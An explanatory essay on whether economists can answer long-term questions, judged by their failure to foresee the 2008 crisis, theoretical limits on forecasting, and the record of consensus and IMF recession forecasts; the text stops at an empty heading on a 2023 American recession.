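# Can Economics Answer the Big Questions of the Coming Decades? The Evidence from Its Record on Past Crises

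## The question economists were asked in 2008, and what an answer would require

Governments and central banks employ economists to forecast the economy and to advise on taxes, interest rates and bank regulation. They also ask economists much longer-term questions, about growth over the coming decades or the cost of a warmer climate. How far to trust the answers depends a good deal on economists' record. It counts against them that most did not foresee the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and that the inflation of 2021 to 2023 surprised many of them again.

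The best-known version of the complaint came from Queen Elizabeth II. On 5 November 2008, seven weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, she visited the London School of Economics, where a professor, Luis Garicano, showed her a display about the credit crunch. Besley and Hennessy (2009), in *The Global Financial Crisis*, quote her as asking, "if these things were so large, how come everyone missed them?" According to Times Higher Education, Garicano told her that "at every stage someone was relying on somebody else" and that everyone thought they were doing the right thing.

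Tim Besley, an economist, and Peter Hennessy, a historian, tried to give the Queen a fuller answer. On 17 June 2009 they held a meeting of 33 people, including themselves, at the British Academy, the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences. On 22 July they sent a letter to Buckingham Palace. They wrote that many people had foreseen the crisis, but nobody had predicted its exact form, timing or ferocity. Banks and regulators had measured risks separately. One large British bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers, but each of them could do the job well without anyone adding up the risks across the financial system. No single authority had jurisdiction over the total. Besley and Hennessy called this "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people" to understand the risks to the system as a whole.

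The 33 participants included the top official of the Treasury, a deputy governor of the Bank of England and a director of the Financial Services Authority, which then regulated British banks. Besley himself was on the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates at the time. Blaming a failure of everybody's imagination puts little blame on any one of these people. That verdict may still be right, though Hodgson (2009) and nine colleagues objected within three weeks, in *Letter to the Queen*, that it did not blame the training and culture of economists.

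### What happened between 2007 and 2009

American house prices more than doubled between 1998 and 2006, according to Weinberg's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*, a short history on a website of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. Over the same years, American households' mortgage debt rose from 61 to 97 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Part of the new lending went to "subprime" borrowers, people with a poor credit history or little money for a down payment. Lenders often bundled these loans into securities, which pay their owners out of the borrowers' monthly payments, and sold the securities to investors around the world.

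Many of the buyers were investment banks and similar firms that paid with money borrowed for very short periods. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry, found that some firms had to borrow tens of billions of dollars afresh every night, with subprime securities as collateral.

That arrangement is vulnerable to a run. In a traditional bank run, depositors rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same, and the bank cannot repay everyone at once because it has lent the money for years. Government deposit insurance had mostly ended such runs in the United States, but it did not cover the overnight lenders of the 2000s. A lender who doubted the collateral could refuse to renew the loan, and the borrower then had to sell securities immediately at whatever price it could get. Each sale pushed down prices for every other firm that held the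 same securities. These firms also had very little money of their own to absorb losses. For example, a firm that owns $100 of securities and owes $97 has nothing left after prices fall by 3 percent.

House prices peaked in 2006 or early 2007, depending on the index. In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas alarmed lenders by announcing that it could not value its subprime mortgages. Bernanke (2018), who chaired the Fed at the time, tracks the panic using the gap between the interest rate banks charged each other for one-month loans and the safe rate that markets expected. The gap opened that August. It widened in the spring of 2008, when the investment bank Bear Stearns was close to failing and JPMorgan Chase bought it with the Fed's help, and rose sharply in September, when Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. It narrowed only after Congress approved a rescue fund for the banks and the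 Fed intervened heavily.

The 2008 crisis was a financial crisis in the strict sense, an episode in which large losses, failures or runs leave the banking system unable to lend and make payments. It came with a recession, a fall in a country's total output. Rich, in *The Great Recession*, puts the fall in American GDP at 4.3 percent, then the largest since the Second World War. Unemployment rose from 5 to 10 percent, and share prices fell 57 percent between October 2007 and March 2009.

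Economists did not anticipate the crisis. Bernanke (2018) points out in *The Real Effects of Disrupted Credit* that they then underestimated the damage, even when they could see how severe the crisis was. The Fed's forecasts for unemployment in 2009 were much too low, even in scenarios its staff had designed to represent extreme financial stress. The Queen asked only about the first failure. The second may be worse for anyone who wants advice from economists, because the crisis was already visible by then.

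### Four different things to ask for

Besley and Hennessy could write that many people foresaw the crisis and that nobody foresaw its timing or form, and mean both, because "seeing it coming" covers several different achievements. Economists can try to predict an event, to estimate its probability, to explain it afterwards, or to work out what a policy would do. (Stock and Watson (2001), in *Vector Autoregressions*, divide up the work of statistically minded macroeconomists in a similar way: they describe data, forecast, infer the structure of the economy and advise.)

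To predict an event is to say that it will happen, and by when. The economist John Kay argues that an extreme prediction, such as that Lehman Brothers will go into liquidation on 15 September, can have no objective basis. If people had good reason to believe it, they would act on it and the firm would most likely fail straight away. This seems right for a named bank and a named day, but it is much less clear that the argument applies to slow events, such as a fall in house prices over several years.

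Asking for a probability is more modest. When the Queen visited the Bank of England in December 2012, an official, Sujit Kapadia, told her that financial crises, like earthquakes, are rare and hard to predict, according to Fox News' *Queen Elizabeth II tours Bank of England*. The comparison is a weaker excuse than it sounds, because seismologists can estimate how often a region has earthquakes, even though they cannot name the day, and engineers build accordingly. The equivalent in economics would be a statement such as "a country where lending has grown this fast has a one-in-five chance of a financial crisis within three years".

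Economists can explain a crisis they didn't predict, just as investigators can explain a plane crash that nobody foresaw. For example, there are two main explanations for why the American recession was so deep. One is household debt, because families who had borrowed heavily cut their spending when house prices fell. The other is the financial panic, which cut off credit to firms and households that could have used it. Bernanke built separate measures of the panic and of the troubles in housing, and tested how well each forecast monthly economic data from 2006 to 2012. The measures of panic did far better. He had led the effort to stop the panic, so the finding suits him, and he grants that it does not rule out an important role for household debt.

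In the autumn of 2008 the US government also had to decide whether to put public money into the banks, and it needed economists to compare what would happen with the rescue and without it. Only one of the two ever happens, so this kind of advice is hard to check even years later.

Policy advice is a type of conditional forecast, which states what will happen if variables such as interest rates or energy prices follow a given path, whereas an unconditional forecast simply states what will happen. People often confuse the two. In the summer of 2007 Frederic Mishkin, then a governor of the Fed, presented reassuring-looking simulations from the Fed's economic model, which critics later cited as a failed prediction. Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, replied in *In defence of the dismal science* (2009) that Mishkin had shown what to expect if no crisis occurred, and that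 this was a reasonable estimate of the effect of the housing decline alone. Lucas's logic is fair, but a listener in 2007 would also have wanted to know how likely a crisis was, and the simulations didn't help with that.

Conditional questions can be useful even when nobody can estimate how likely the condition is. In 2005 the British Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority rehearsed what would happen if a bank failed. *Financial and Economic Horizon-scanning* (Besley and Hennessy 2010), a second letter to the Queen, reports that better legislation for such a failure was needed but never materialised because nobody treated it as a priority.

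A bad record at one of these tasks is therefore only weak evidence about the others. But the tasks do depend on each other. A regulator deciding whether to restrain lending this year needs some idea of both how likely a crisis is and what the restraint would do.

### Base rates, misses and false alarms

Judging a forecaster of rare events takes some arithmetic. The base rate is how often an event happens overall, regardless of warning signs. A miss is an event that came without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning that was not followed by an event. The invented numbers below describe a warning system applied to 1,000 "country-years" (for example, 20 countries watched for 50 years). The base rate is 4 percent, so a financial crisis follows in 40 of them.

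| | Crisis followed | No crisis followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 30 | 96 (false alarms) | 126 |
| No warning | 10 (misses) | 864 | 874 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the system's 126 warnings, or 24 percent, are correct, even though it detects three out of four crises and gives a false alarm in only one calm year out of ten. Calm years are so much more common than crises that even a low error rate among them produces many false alarms. After a few of these, a finance minister might well start ignoring the warnings.

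A warning that is usually wrong can still be well worth having, because crises on the scale of 2008 are expensive. Here the warning raises the estimated chance of a crisis from 4 percent to 24 percent. If a precaution would prevent the crisis entirely, that increase lowers the point at which the precaution becomes worthwhile, from a crisis costing 25 times as much as the precaution to one costing a little over four times as much.

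Accuracy alone is a poor way to score such a system. It gives the right signal in 894 cases out of 1,000, but a forecaster who never warns of a crisis is right in 960 and misses every crisis. One who warns every year catches them all but also raises 960 false alarms. Most real systems can move between these extremes. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer crises but raises more false alarms.

The same bookkeeping applies to people. After 2008 journalists and economists went looking for those who had been right, and found some, among them Robert Shiller of Yale University, who had regularly argued that American house prices were unsustainable. Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, is wary of this exercise. There are always naysayers, he writes in The National's *Why the experts failed to foresee the crisis*, and they are often wrong. Anyone who collects only the warnings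 that came true is reading a single cell of the table. (None of this shows that Shiller was merely lucky. To find out, one would have to count his other warnings too.)

A single outcome also cannot show whether a probability was right. If an economist puts the chance of a crisis at 24 percent and no crisis comes, she may still have been right. Crises should follow about 24 of every hundred such forecasts, and it takes roughly a hundred forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a bad one.

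### The longer questions, and three views of the failure

Four large questions for the coming decades differ in how much past evidence can help answer them. Financial stability is the most favourable case, because panics have recurred around the world for hundreds of years and economists can count them. Growth in output per person over the next half-century is harder to forecast, because there are few independent past cases and forecasters will wait decades to learn whether they were right. Estimates of climate damage are conditional forecasts about temperatures that no modern economy has experienced. Artificial intelligence may bring structural change, a lasting change in how the economy works, so that relations estimated on past data no longer hold when economists forecast its effects on output, jobs and wages. The table above is of little use for questions that have no base rate.

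Whether 2008 should lower our confidence in economists' answers to these questions depends on why they failed, and there are three main views. Lucas argues that nobody will ever have models that forecast sudden falls in the value of financial assets, because traders would act on the forecast at once, so the failure doesn't count against the field. Rajan argues in *The National* that economists already had models of liquidity shortages, reckless bankers and irrational markets, and could have seen the danger if they had combined them and asked what was happening around them. *The Financial Crisis and the Systemic Failure of Academic Economics* (Colander, Föllmer and colleagues, 2009) argues that the field's standard models leave out crises by design, and that its research agenda has crowded out work on what causes them.

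These views are closer than their tone suggests. Rajan thinks specialists failed to talk to each other partly because the profession rewards careful, narrow work, which is itself a criticism of incentives. Richard Herring, a professor of international banking, told Knowledge at Wharton that many economists spotted the housing bubble but did not grasp what it implied for short-term lending against mortgage securities. His example fits Rajan's account well. Bernanke compares the failure to foresee the crisis to a bridge collapse, after which engineers improve design and inspection but leave basic physics alone. But he thinks the failure to foresee how much damage the crisis would do shows that the standard models need significant rethinking.

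The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) rejected "the refrain that no one could have seen this coming" and concluded that the crisis was avoidable. Lucas's argument does not really answer that claim. The Fed had the power to set prudent standards for mortgage lending. To use that power, it had to know that a large fall in house prices was possible and that firms which borrowed overnight against mortgages might not survive one, but it did not have to know that Lehman Brothers would fail in September 2008.

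## Theoretical arguments about what can and cannot be forecast

If nobody could have forecast the 2008 crisis, we can learn little about economists from their failure to do so. Theorists have offered several reasons, some dating to the 1920s, why economic forecasting might be impossible in principle. Most of these arguments are good, but they rule out less than the people who cite them tend to think.

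### A crash known to be coming tomorrow would happen today

Lucas based his 2009 defence on the economist Eugene Fama's efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that the price of a financial asset reflects all the relevant information that is generally available. Lucas writes that if an economist had a formula that reliably forecast crises a week in advance, the formula would become part of that information. Traders would sell as soon as it signalled a crisis, so prices would fall a week early and the forecast date would be wrong. Brookings' *What should economists be doing?*, an opinion piece, calls an economist with a known and demonstrable ability to forecast crashes "a logical impossibility".

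The conclusion follows only for a public, dated forecast that traders believe and that concerns something they can sell. The argument doesn't apply directly to next year's unemployment rate, because that isn't an asset traders can sell.

The argument also doesn't rule out forecasting a probability, even if the forecast is public and everyone believes it. Suppose a share is worth $100 if no financial crisis comes in the next three years and $60 if one does. (This leaves out interest and the extra return that investors want for bearing risk.) While everyone puts the chance of a crisis at 4 percent, the share sells for $98.40. A trusted economist then announces that the chance has risen to 24 percent, and the price drops at once to $90.40. Nobody can profit from her information any more. But the chance of a crisis is still 24 percent unless somebody acts to reduce it, and the forecast gives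 a regulator a reason to do so.

Lucas draws the stronger lesson that governments should not hope to hire officials who will spot a bubble and burst it in time: "If these people exist, we will not be able to afford them." The joke rests on the assumption that whatever a regulator needs to know would also make a trader rich. In the example, that knowledge is worth nothing to a trader once the price has moved. Lucas also compares pre-emptive action on the scale of the later rescue to turning abruptly off the road because an oncoming driver might swerve into your lane. This is a fair objection to very expensive precautions but a weak one to cheaper ones, such as stricter mortgage standards. Kay grants that Lucas has an important insight about predictions that specify a date, but thinks a wise sovereign who got Lucas's answer would "seek counsel elsewhere".

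Some critics reject the efficient-market hypothesis itself. Bouchaud (2019), in *Econophysics*, argues that share prices move by about 2 percent a day, far more than changes in the value of firms can explain, and that news accounts for only a small part of the movement. Bouchaud, a physicist at an investment firm, sees crises as collective effects, in which people react to each other and a small change sometimes has a huge result. Lucas, by contrast, thinks the known exceptions to the hypothesis are too small to matter for macroeconomics. The disagreement makes little difference to dated forecasts, because if small changes can set off a crash, its date is still hard to predict, though for a different reason.

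### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An older argument applies to economic forecasts in general, not only to forecasts of asset prices. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory. He wrote in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause people to act in ways that changed the outcome. He concluded that statistics and economic theory alone could never make economic forecasting possible.

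Suppose that a country has a 40 percent chance of a financial crisis if nobody says anything, and that banks and regulators heed warnings, so that each percentage point a forecaster announces lowers the true chance by half a point. If she announces 40 percent, the chance falls to 20 percent and her announcement is false. If she announces 20 percent, people relax somewhat, the chance is 30 percent, and she is wrong again. But one announcement does come true. Calling it *p*, she needs

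*p* = 0.4 − 0.5*p*, so 1.5*p* = 0.4 and *p* ≈ 0.27.

If she announces 27 percent, people take just enough care to make the chance 27 percent.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a self-consistent forecast of this kind exists under two conditions. The outcome must stay within fixed limits, as a probability does, and the response must be continuous, so that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the proof as a drawing. The announcement runs along the bottom of a square and the outcome runs up the side, so the response is a line from the left edge to the right edge. If the line is drawn without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal, where outcome and announcement are equal.

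Governments often respond in jumps, though. Suppose the chance of a crisis is 40 percent, but the government will cut it to 10 percent if a forecaster announces a figure of 30 percent or more. Any announcement below 30 percent is then too low, and any announcement of 30 percent or more is too high. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can still be right on average by choosing at random between announcements. In this example, she could announce just under 30 percent two times out of three, and exactly 30 percent the third time. Crises would then follow 30 percent of her announcements, in line with the figures she gave.

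Her forecasts would also be nearly useless, because they barely differ between occasions when the chance is really 40 percent and occasions when it is 10 percent. Perdomo shows that a forecast can match outcomes on average, and pass much stricter tests too, while explaining none of the variation in them. A forecast that comes true also may not be the most helpful one. In the earlier example, announcing a 40 percent chance lowers the actual chance to 20 percent, while the accurate announcement leaves it at 27 percent. An official might therefore be tempted to exaggerate, but this would stop working once people noticed and stopped listening.

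The 1954 result has other difficulties. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that even where a correct prediction exists, the forecaster can find it only if she knows how people will respond, including how far they will believe her. She might learn this by trial and error if people's reactions are mild. In the example with *p* ≈ 0.27, if she always announces the chance that resulted from her last announcement, she gets 40, 20, 30, 25 and 27.5 percent, which move closer to the correct prediction. If people react more strongly, the same procedure can overshoot by more each time.

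Palacio-Vera also distinguishes situations where people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a traffic jam, from those where they do the same, as depositors do in a bank run. In a run, contradictory forecasts can each be correct if people believe them. If the chance of a run is 10 percent when people expect calm and 90 percent when they expect panic, either figure is accurate once people believe it. A central bank that understands this has a good reason to announce the lower figure, so its public reassurances in a crisis are poor evidence of what its economists privately think.

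### Policies that change how people behave

Lucas made his name with *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), which attacked the practice of estimating equations from past data and then using them to simulate a new policy. He argued that because these equations describe the decisions of households and firms, and people decide differently under a different policy, a new policy changes the equations, so the simulation uses the wrong ones.

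His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Most of the large models of the day implied that a government could buy permanently lower unemployment with permanently higher inflation. Lucas asks why the relation exists at all. A baker who sees the price of bread rise by 5 percent cannot immediately tell whether bread has become more valuable or all prices are rising. If she expected general inflation of 2 percent, she takes part of the other 3 points for good news about bread, and bakes more. If the government then holds inflation at 5 percent, bakers come to expect 5 percent and go back to baking the usual amount. In Lucas's model,

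output above normal = θ × β × (actual price level − expected price level).

Here β measures how strongly producers respond to a better relative price, and θ is the share of a price surprise that they attribute to their own market. The value of θ also depends on policy. It equals τ² / (τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of prices in a single market around the general level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If the two variances are equal, θ is one half. If erratic policy then triples σ², θ falls to one quarter and the same surprise raises output by half as much. An economist relying on a curve estimated in calmer years would then get both its position and its slope wrong.

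The errors can be large. Another of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that invest. Firms rush to use the credit if they expect it to last only about a year and not return for about five years. He calculates that such a credit could raise investment roughly 4.5 times as much as one they expect to be permanent. A more realistic treatment of delays would probably lower that figure somewhat.

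Lucas considered short-term forecasts good and wrote that his conclusion was "of only occasional significance" for them. Forecasters already corrected for drift, for example by lowering an equation's constant after a run of forecasts that were too high. But a model corrected this way can forecast next quarter well and still be useless for comparing policies.

How much the critique matters in practice depends on how fast people adapt, and the evidence is mixed. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith used more than a century of British data and nearly a century of American data, and found large shifts in wage equations when the behaviour of inflation changed. The two main shifts came when countries left the gold standard in 1914 and when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates broke down in the late 1960s. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*,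 Blanchard found that the Fed's change of policy in October 1979 had little direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but a substantial effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. One plausible reading is that bond traders follow the central bank more closely than most people who set wages do.

The critique also allows for policy advice. Lucas called conditional forecasting "entirely operational" when the government follows a stable rule that people understand, since economists can then estimate how behaviour varies with the rule. He saw no hope of accurately forecasting the effects of improvised measures. By that standard, the bank rescue of autumn 2008 was close to the worst case for forecasting, because it was improvised. Yet in his 2009 article Lucas wrote that models much like the Fed's had given very accurate estimates of the fall in private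 spending over the two quarters after Lehman failed. Bernanke's account seems to conflict with this, since he says the Fed's unemployment forecasts for 2009 were much too low, but the two men are describing different variables.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which can be analyzed statistically, from uncertainty, which cannot. *WARNING* (Lo and Mueller, 2010) illustrates risk with the odds at a roulette table and uncertainty with the likelihood of peace in the Middle East within five years. John Maynard Keynes made a similar point in 1937, when he saw no scientific basis for calculating probabilities for such things as the price of copper twenty years ahead or the obsolescence of a new invention.

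This view assumes that a probability needs either known odds or a long run of similar cases. There have been enough financial crises to meet that condition reasonably well, but the long-run effects of a new technology don't meet it. A forecaster can still state a probability for a one-off event as a degree of belief, and others can score her forecasts over a hundred such events. But if she puts a 10 percent chance on some effect of AI, she has much less evidence for that figure than a historian of banking has for a base rate of 4 percent.

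Lo and Mueller prefer a scale of uncertainty to Knight's two categories. In an honest casino that posts its odds, a gambler needs only arithmetic to calculate her chances. If an honest casino keeps its odds secret, she can work them out by watching enough games. They think most of economics resembles a casino that may be dishonest and sometimes changes its rules without notice, so watching more games helps only up to a point. They attribute nearly all failures of quantitative models in finance to methods suited to less uncertainty than the modeller actually faced. This claim is hard to test, because after any failure one can say that the uncertainty was greater than the modeller assumed.

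David Hendry and Grayham Mizon explain more exactly what happens when the rules change. In VoxEU's *Why DSGEs crash during crises*, they distinguish between an unlucky draw from a known distribution and a shift in the distribution itself. The most damaging kind of shift is a "location shift", a sudden change in an average. Suppose a country's unemployment rate has averaged 5 percent for decades, and half of any gap from that average closes within a year. A forecaster's model captures this perfectly. Then the average rises to 8 percent and unemployment settles there. The model still predicts that unemployment will move halfway back to 5 percent, so its forecast is 6.5 percent every year, 1.5 points too low, until the forecaster changes it. Someone who knew no economics and simply repeated last year's figure would be exactly right from the second year on.

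Something like this happened with British output after the Covid-19 lockdowns. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, fitted a crude model that uses only the previous month's output to data for 2019 and 2020. It fitted those two years very badly but forecast the next eighteen months well. When they added terms to capture the lockdown months, the model fitted the past closely but forecast very badly. They also show that changes elsewhere in a model do much less harm as long as the average stays the same, because the forecasts are then sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

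Hendry and Mizon (2012) conclude that good policy advice requires understanding how an economy works, but accurate forecasts may not. So a failed forecast does not prove that economists misunderstood the economy, and a forecaster with a good record may understand very little. According to VoxEU, markets can be unpredictable because distributions shift, whether or not the markets are efficient. The failure to foresee the 2008 crisis is therefore not evidence that prices had been right beforehand, which weakens one possible use of Lucas's 2009 argument.

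### Short and noisy data

Economic data might also hold too little information for anyone to forecast well. Ormerod and Mounfield (2000), in *Random Matrix Theory and the Failure of Macro-economic Forecasts*, tested this with annual growth in output per person in 17 rich countries, mostly from 1871 to 1994. For each country, they lined up 13 copies of the growth series, each shifted one year further back than the last, and calculated the correlation between every pair. They summarised these correlations in 13 numbers called eigenvalues. If past growth held no information about later growth, all 13 would be fairly close to 1. A regular cycle would make a few of them much larger.

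In 5,000 sets of random numbers of the same size, the eigenvalues ranged from 0.33 to 2.01 by chance alone. Only the United States and the United Kingdom had any above that range, and their largest were only slightly above it, at 2.17 and 2.18. As a check, Ormerod and Mounfield ran the same test on sunspots, which scientists can forecast, and got a largest eigenvalue of 5.39. They concluded that no economic theory or statistical technique could substantially improve forecasts of growth.

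That goes well beyond the evidence. The test uses only past growth, so it cannot show that interest rates, house prices or lending are uninformative. It leaves out, for example, the historical evidence that credit booms raise the risk of a crisis. Even on whether past growth predicts future growth, the result is less clear than the conclusion. When Ormerod and Mounfield compared all the countries' eigenvalues with the random ones, the difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.073, against the usual threshold of 0.05). With quarterly American data since 1947, the largest eigenvalue was 3.32, against a maximum of 2.54 for random numbers, which suggests some predictability.

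They are right, however, that the data are scarce, and location shifts make the problem worse. A longer series reduces noise but mixes periods in which the economy worked differently. Lucas noticed in 1976 that forecasters rarely used American data from before 1947, although annual figures back to 1929 were easy to get. They had probably judged that the Depression and the war would mislead them, but leaving out those years removed the only deep slump from their data.

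### What remains possible

Together, these arguments count most strongly against the forecast that the public most wanted in 2008, a reliable public date for the crash. They still allow a forecaster to estimate that the risk of a crisis has risen, provided that there are enough past crises to learn from and that she has some idea of how people will react to the forecast. They also leave room for conditional forecasts, more so for policies that people already know than for improvised ones.

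Explanations are safer than forecasts, because nobody can change the past by reacting to an account of it. But the path of output alone may not show what caused a slump. In simulations, Hendry and Mizon produced almost the same slump by changing quite different parts of an artificial economy. Large shifts can help explain events, since they show which variables move together when one of them changes sharply.

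Structural change threatens long-run work the most because a longer period is more likely to include a break. Hendry and Mizon divide British unemployment between 1860 and 2011 into four periods with different averages, separated by breaks around 1914, 1939 and 1979. Three breaks in about 150 years is a rate of 2 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of a break is about 4 percent during a two-year forecast and nearly two in three during a fifty-year projection. The estimate is rough because it rests on only three breaks, which Hendry and Mizon identified with hindsight. But even at a much lower rate, a projection of growth or climate damage to the 2070s would face a substantial chance of a break, and the rate can't be used to predict what the economy would look like afterwards.

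## The record of published forecasts of recessions and inflation

Theory allows for useful forecasts, and this section examines how useful published ones have been. Forecasters publish growth forecasts for dozens of countries every month and cannot change them afterwards, so anyone can count how many recessions they predicted.

### Five recessions out of 153

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, made this count for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Their main source is Consensus Economics, which collects mostly private-sector forecasts and publishes their average, known as the consensus. They define a recession as a calendar year in which output fell. They found 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, a base rate of 12 percent.

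Consensus forecasts made in April of the year before predicted 5 of the 153 recessions, along with 8 that did not occur. The forecasts became more accurate as the year approached and then passed.

| Date of the consensus forecast | Recessions foreseen, of 153 | False alarms | Average overestimate of growth in recession years (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 |
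| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 |

Consensus forecasts made in October of the recession year, when little of the year was left to predict, still missed 35 recessions. American forecasts for 2009 followed the usual pattern. In January 2008 the consensus was for growth of about 3 percent, and forecasters lowered it gradually over the next two years until it roughly matched the actual fall of about 3 percent.

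The earliest consensus forecasts were right in 1,150 country-years, slightly fewer than the 1,153 that someone would have gotten right by always predicting growth. When the consensus predicted growth, a recession followed 11.4 percent of the time, against 11.7 percent overall, so a forecast of growth gave readers almost no information about the risk. The rare predictions of recession were more informative. Five out of 13 came true, about three times the overall rate, though 13 is a very small sample.

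This way of counting is a bit unfair to forecasters, because a growth forecast is a single number. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30 percent chance that output will fall by 2 percent next year and a 70 percent chance that it will grow by 3 percent. If she publishes the average, growth of 1.5 percent, and a recession comes, her forecast counts as a miss, even though she had put the risk at more than double the base rate.

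But if forecasters had been doing this, they would have predicted noticeably lower growth for the years that turned out to be recessions than for other years. In April of the year before a recession, their average forecast for the recession year was 3 percent growth, very close to the average for all years. The two averages began to separate only around the middle of that year. So about eighteen months ahead, forecasters mostly had not noticed any raised risk.

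The 153 recessions also provide fewer than 153 separate tests, because 40 of them happened in 2009. Consensus forecasts predicted none of the 70 recessions before 2008 and 5 of the 83 from 2008 on. Part of the improvement may be because some of the 83 were later years of long slumps, which should be easier to predict than the first year. Greek output, for example, fell every year from 2008 to 2013.

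The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and monitors their economies, publishes forecasts each April and October, and these were no better than the consensus. Its April forecasts for the following year predicted 6 of the 153 recessions and raised 14 false alarms. The correlation between the IMF's errors and those of the consensus was above 0.9.

Older studies found very similar results. A single country has too few recessions for reliable statistics, as the San Francisco Fed's *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* points out, so Prakash Loungani, an economist at the IMF, pooled data from many countries. His *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts* (2000) examined forecasts from 1989 to 1998 and called the record of failure to predict recessions "virtually unblemished". In a newspaper article that December, *The Arcane Art of Predicting Recessions*, he reported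 that forecasters had predicted only 2 of the 60 recessions of the 1990s a year in advance. He also recalled that Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Fed, told colleagues in August 1990, a month after a recession had begun, that anyone who thought one was already under way was "reasonably certain to be wrong".

### Lack of information or lack of incentive

Forecasters may miss recessions because they cannot see them coming, or because they have little to gain from predicting them. The case for the second explanation is partly anecdotal. Loungani quotes the forecasting expert Victor Zarnowitz, who wrote that predicting a downturn is always unpopular and that predicting one too early can harm the forecaster. Gary Shilling, a private forecaster, said that "whistle-blowers are unemployable". A forecaster who is wrong along with everyone else keeps her job, so she has a reason to stay close to the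 average forecast.

The way forecasters revise their figures gives some statistical evidence. If a forecaster uses everything she knows each time, she changes her forecast only in response to news, and nobody can predict her next revision from her last one. An and colleagues tested this with the equation

later revision = α + β × earlier revision,

where the earlier revision runs from October to April and the later one from April to October of the target year. If forecasters use all their information, β is zero. For the consensus it was 0.35. So after forecasters had cut a country's growth forecast by one point, they typically cut it by another third of a point over the next six months.

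Forecasters may revise this smoothly because they hold back bad news to avoid alarming customers and bosses. The cause could also be psychological. The economist William Nordhaus thought that people break good or bad news to themselves too slowly. A more innocent explanation is that forecasters each see different, unreliable signs of trouble and sensibly adjust their forecasts only part of the way. The average forecast then moves gradually even if nobody is smoothing on purpose. The IMF's figures fit this explanation fairly well, since they come from one institution and their β was lower, at 0.21 (and only 0.09 for advanced economies).

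An and colleagues also looked at booms, years when growth was more than one standard deviation above a country's average. Forecasters missed those too, and their forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low in December of a boom year. An and colleagues take this as some support for the explanation that forecasters lacked information, since forecasters who were only afraid of announcing bad news should have had no trouble predicting booms. The support is weak, because a forecaster who fears standing out has as much reason to avoid predicting a boom as a recession.

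More recently, Aktuğ and Rezghi (2025), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts*, examined the IMF's forecasts of more than 10 variables in over 150 countries. They found that its forecasters overreact to news, though less so when the news is bad. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasters generally smooth their forecasts by revising too little.

Lack of information seems to explain the earliest forecasts better than incentives do. The IMF doesn't have to please an investment bank's customers, yet in April of the year before a recession its forecasts were just as optimistic as the private sector's. According to Loungani, the forecasts could also be similar because the two groups copy each other and both rely on governments' forecasts. Unforeseeable currency and debt crises can't explain the misses, because the pattern hardly changed when An and colleagues left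 out recessions that followed such crises. Incentives could matter more in the following months, when forecasters knew something was wrong but still cut their figures by too little.

### Forecasting the recovery

Even after a recession had started, the IMF's forecasts barely distinguished recessions that would end within a year from those that would last longer. *There Will Be Growth in the Spring* (An and Loungani, 2020) examined 436 recessions between 1990 and 2019, of which 291 ended within a year and 145 continued into a second. In April of the first year, the IMF predicted a recovery in 269 of the 291 short recessions (92%) and in 132 of the 145 long ones (91%).

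The IMF nearly always predicts a recovery, and it is right about as often as recessions are short. Recessions continued 33 percent of the time when it predicted a recovery and 37 percent of the time when it predicted a second bad year. Even in October of the second year, it was forecasting growth for that year in about 40 percent of the long recessions.

These misses can be expensive. An and Loungani note that in 2010, forecasts of a robust recovery led many rich countries to start cutting their deficits, a step many observers later thought premature. An and Loungani think governments should plan for a continued recession as well as for the recovery in the main forecast.

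An and Loungani published their paper in April 2020, when the IMF was predicting that all 12 of the major economies they list would grow in 2021. Forecasters estimated the pandemic's economic effects reasonably well once it had arrived. According to Kammer (2023), in *Alfred Kammer's Remarks at the ECB Forum*, the IMF's spring 2020 forecast for the euro area was off by only about one percentage point. Kammer is an IMF official describing his own institution's work, but the result is plausible because lockdowns were by then visibly closing shops and factories.

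Professional forecasters have also done fairly well against statistical methods since then. *LGB+* (2026) compares the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American survey, with standard statistical models and machine learning. It concludes that human judgement and up-to-date information give survey forecasters an advantage when policy shifts change how the economy behaves. The post-pandemic test for GDP covers only about 13 quarters, from 2022 to early 2025.

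*An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that the IMF's short-term growth forecasts had little bias, but that its forecasts for two to five years ahead tended to be too high.

### The American recession of 2023

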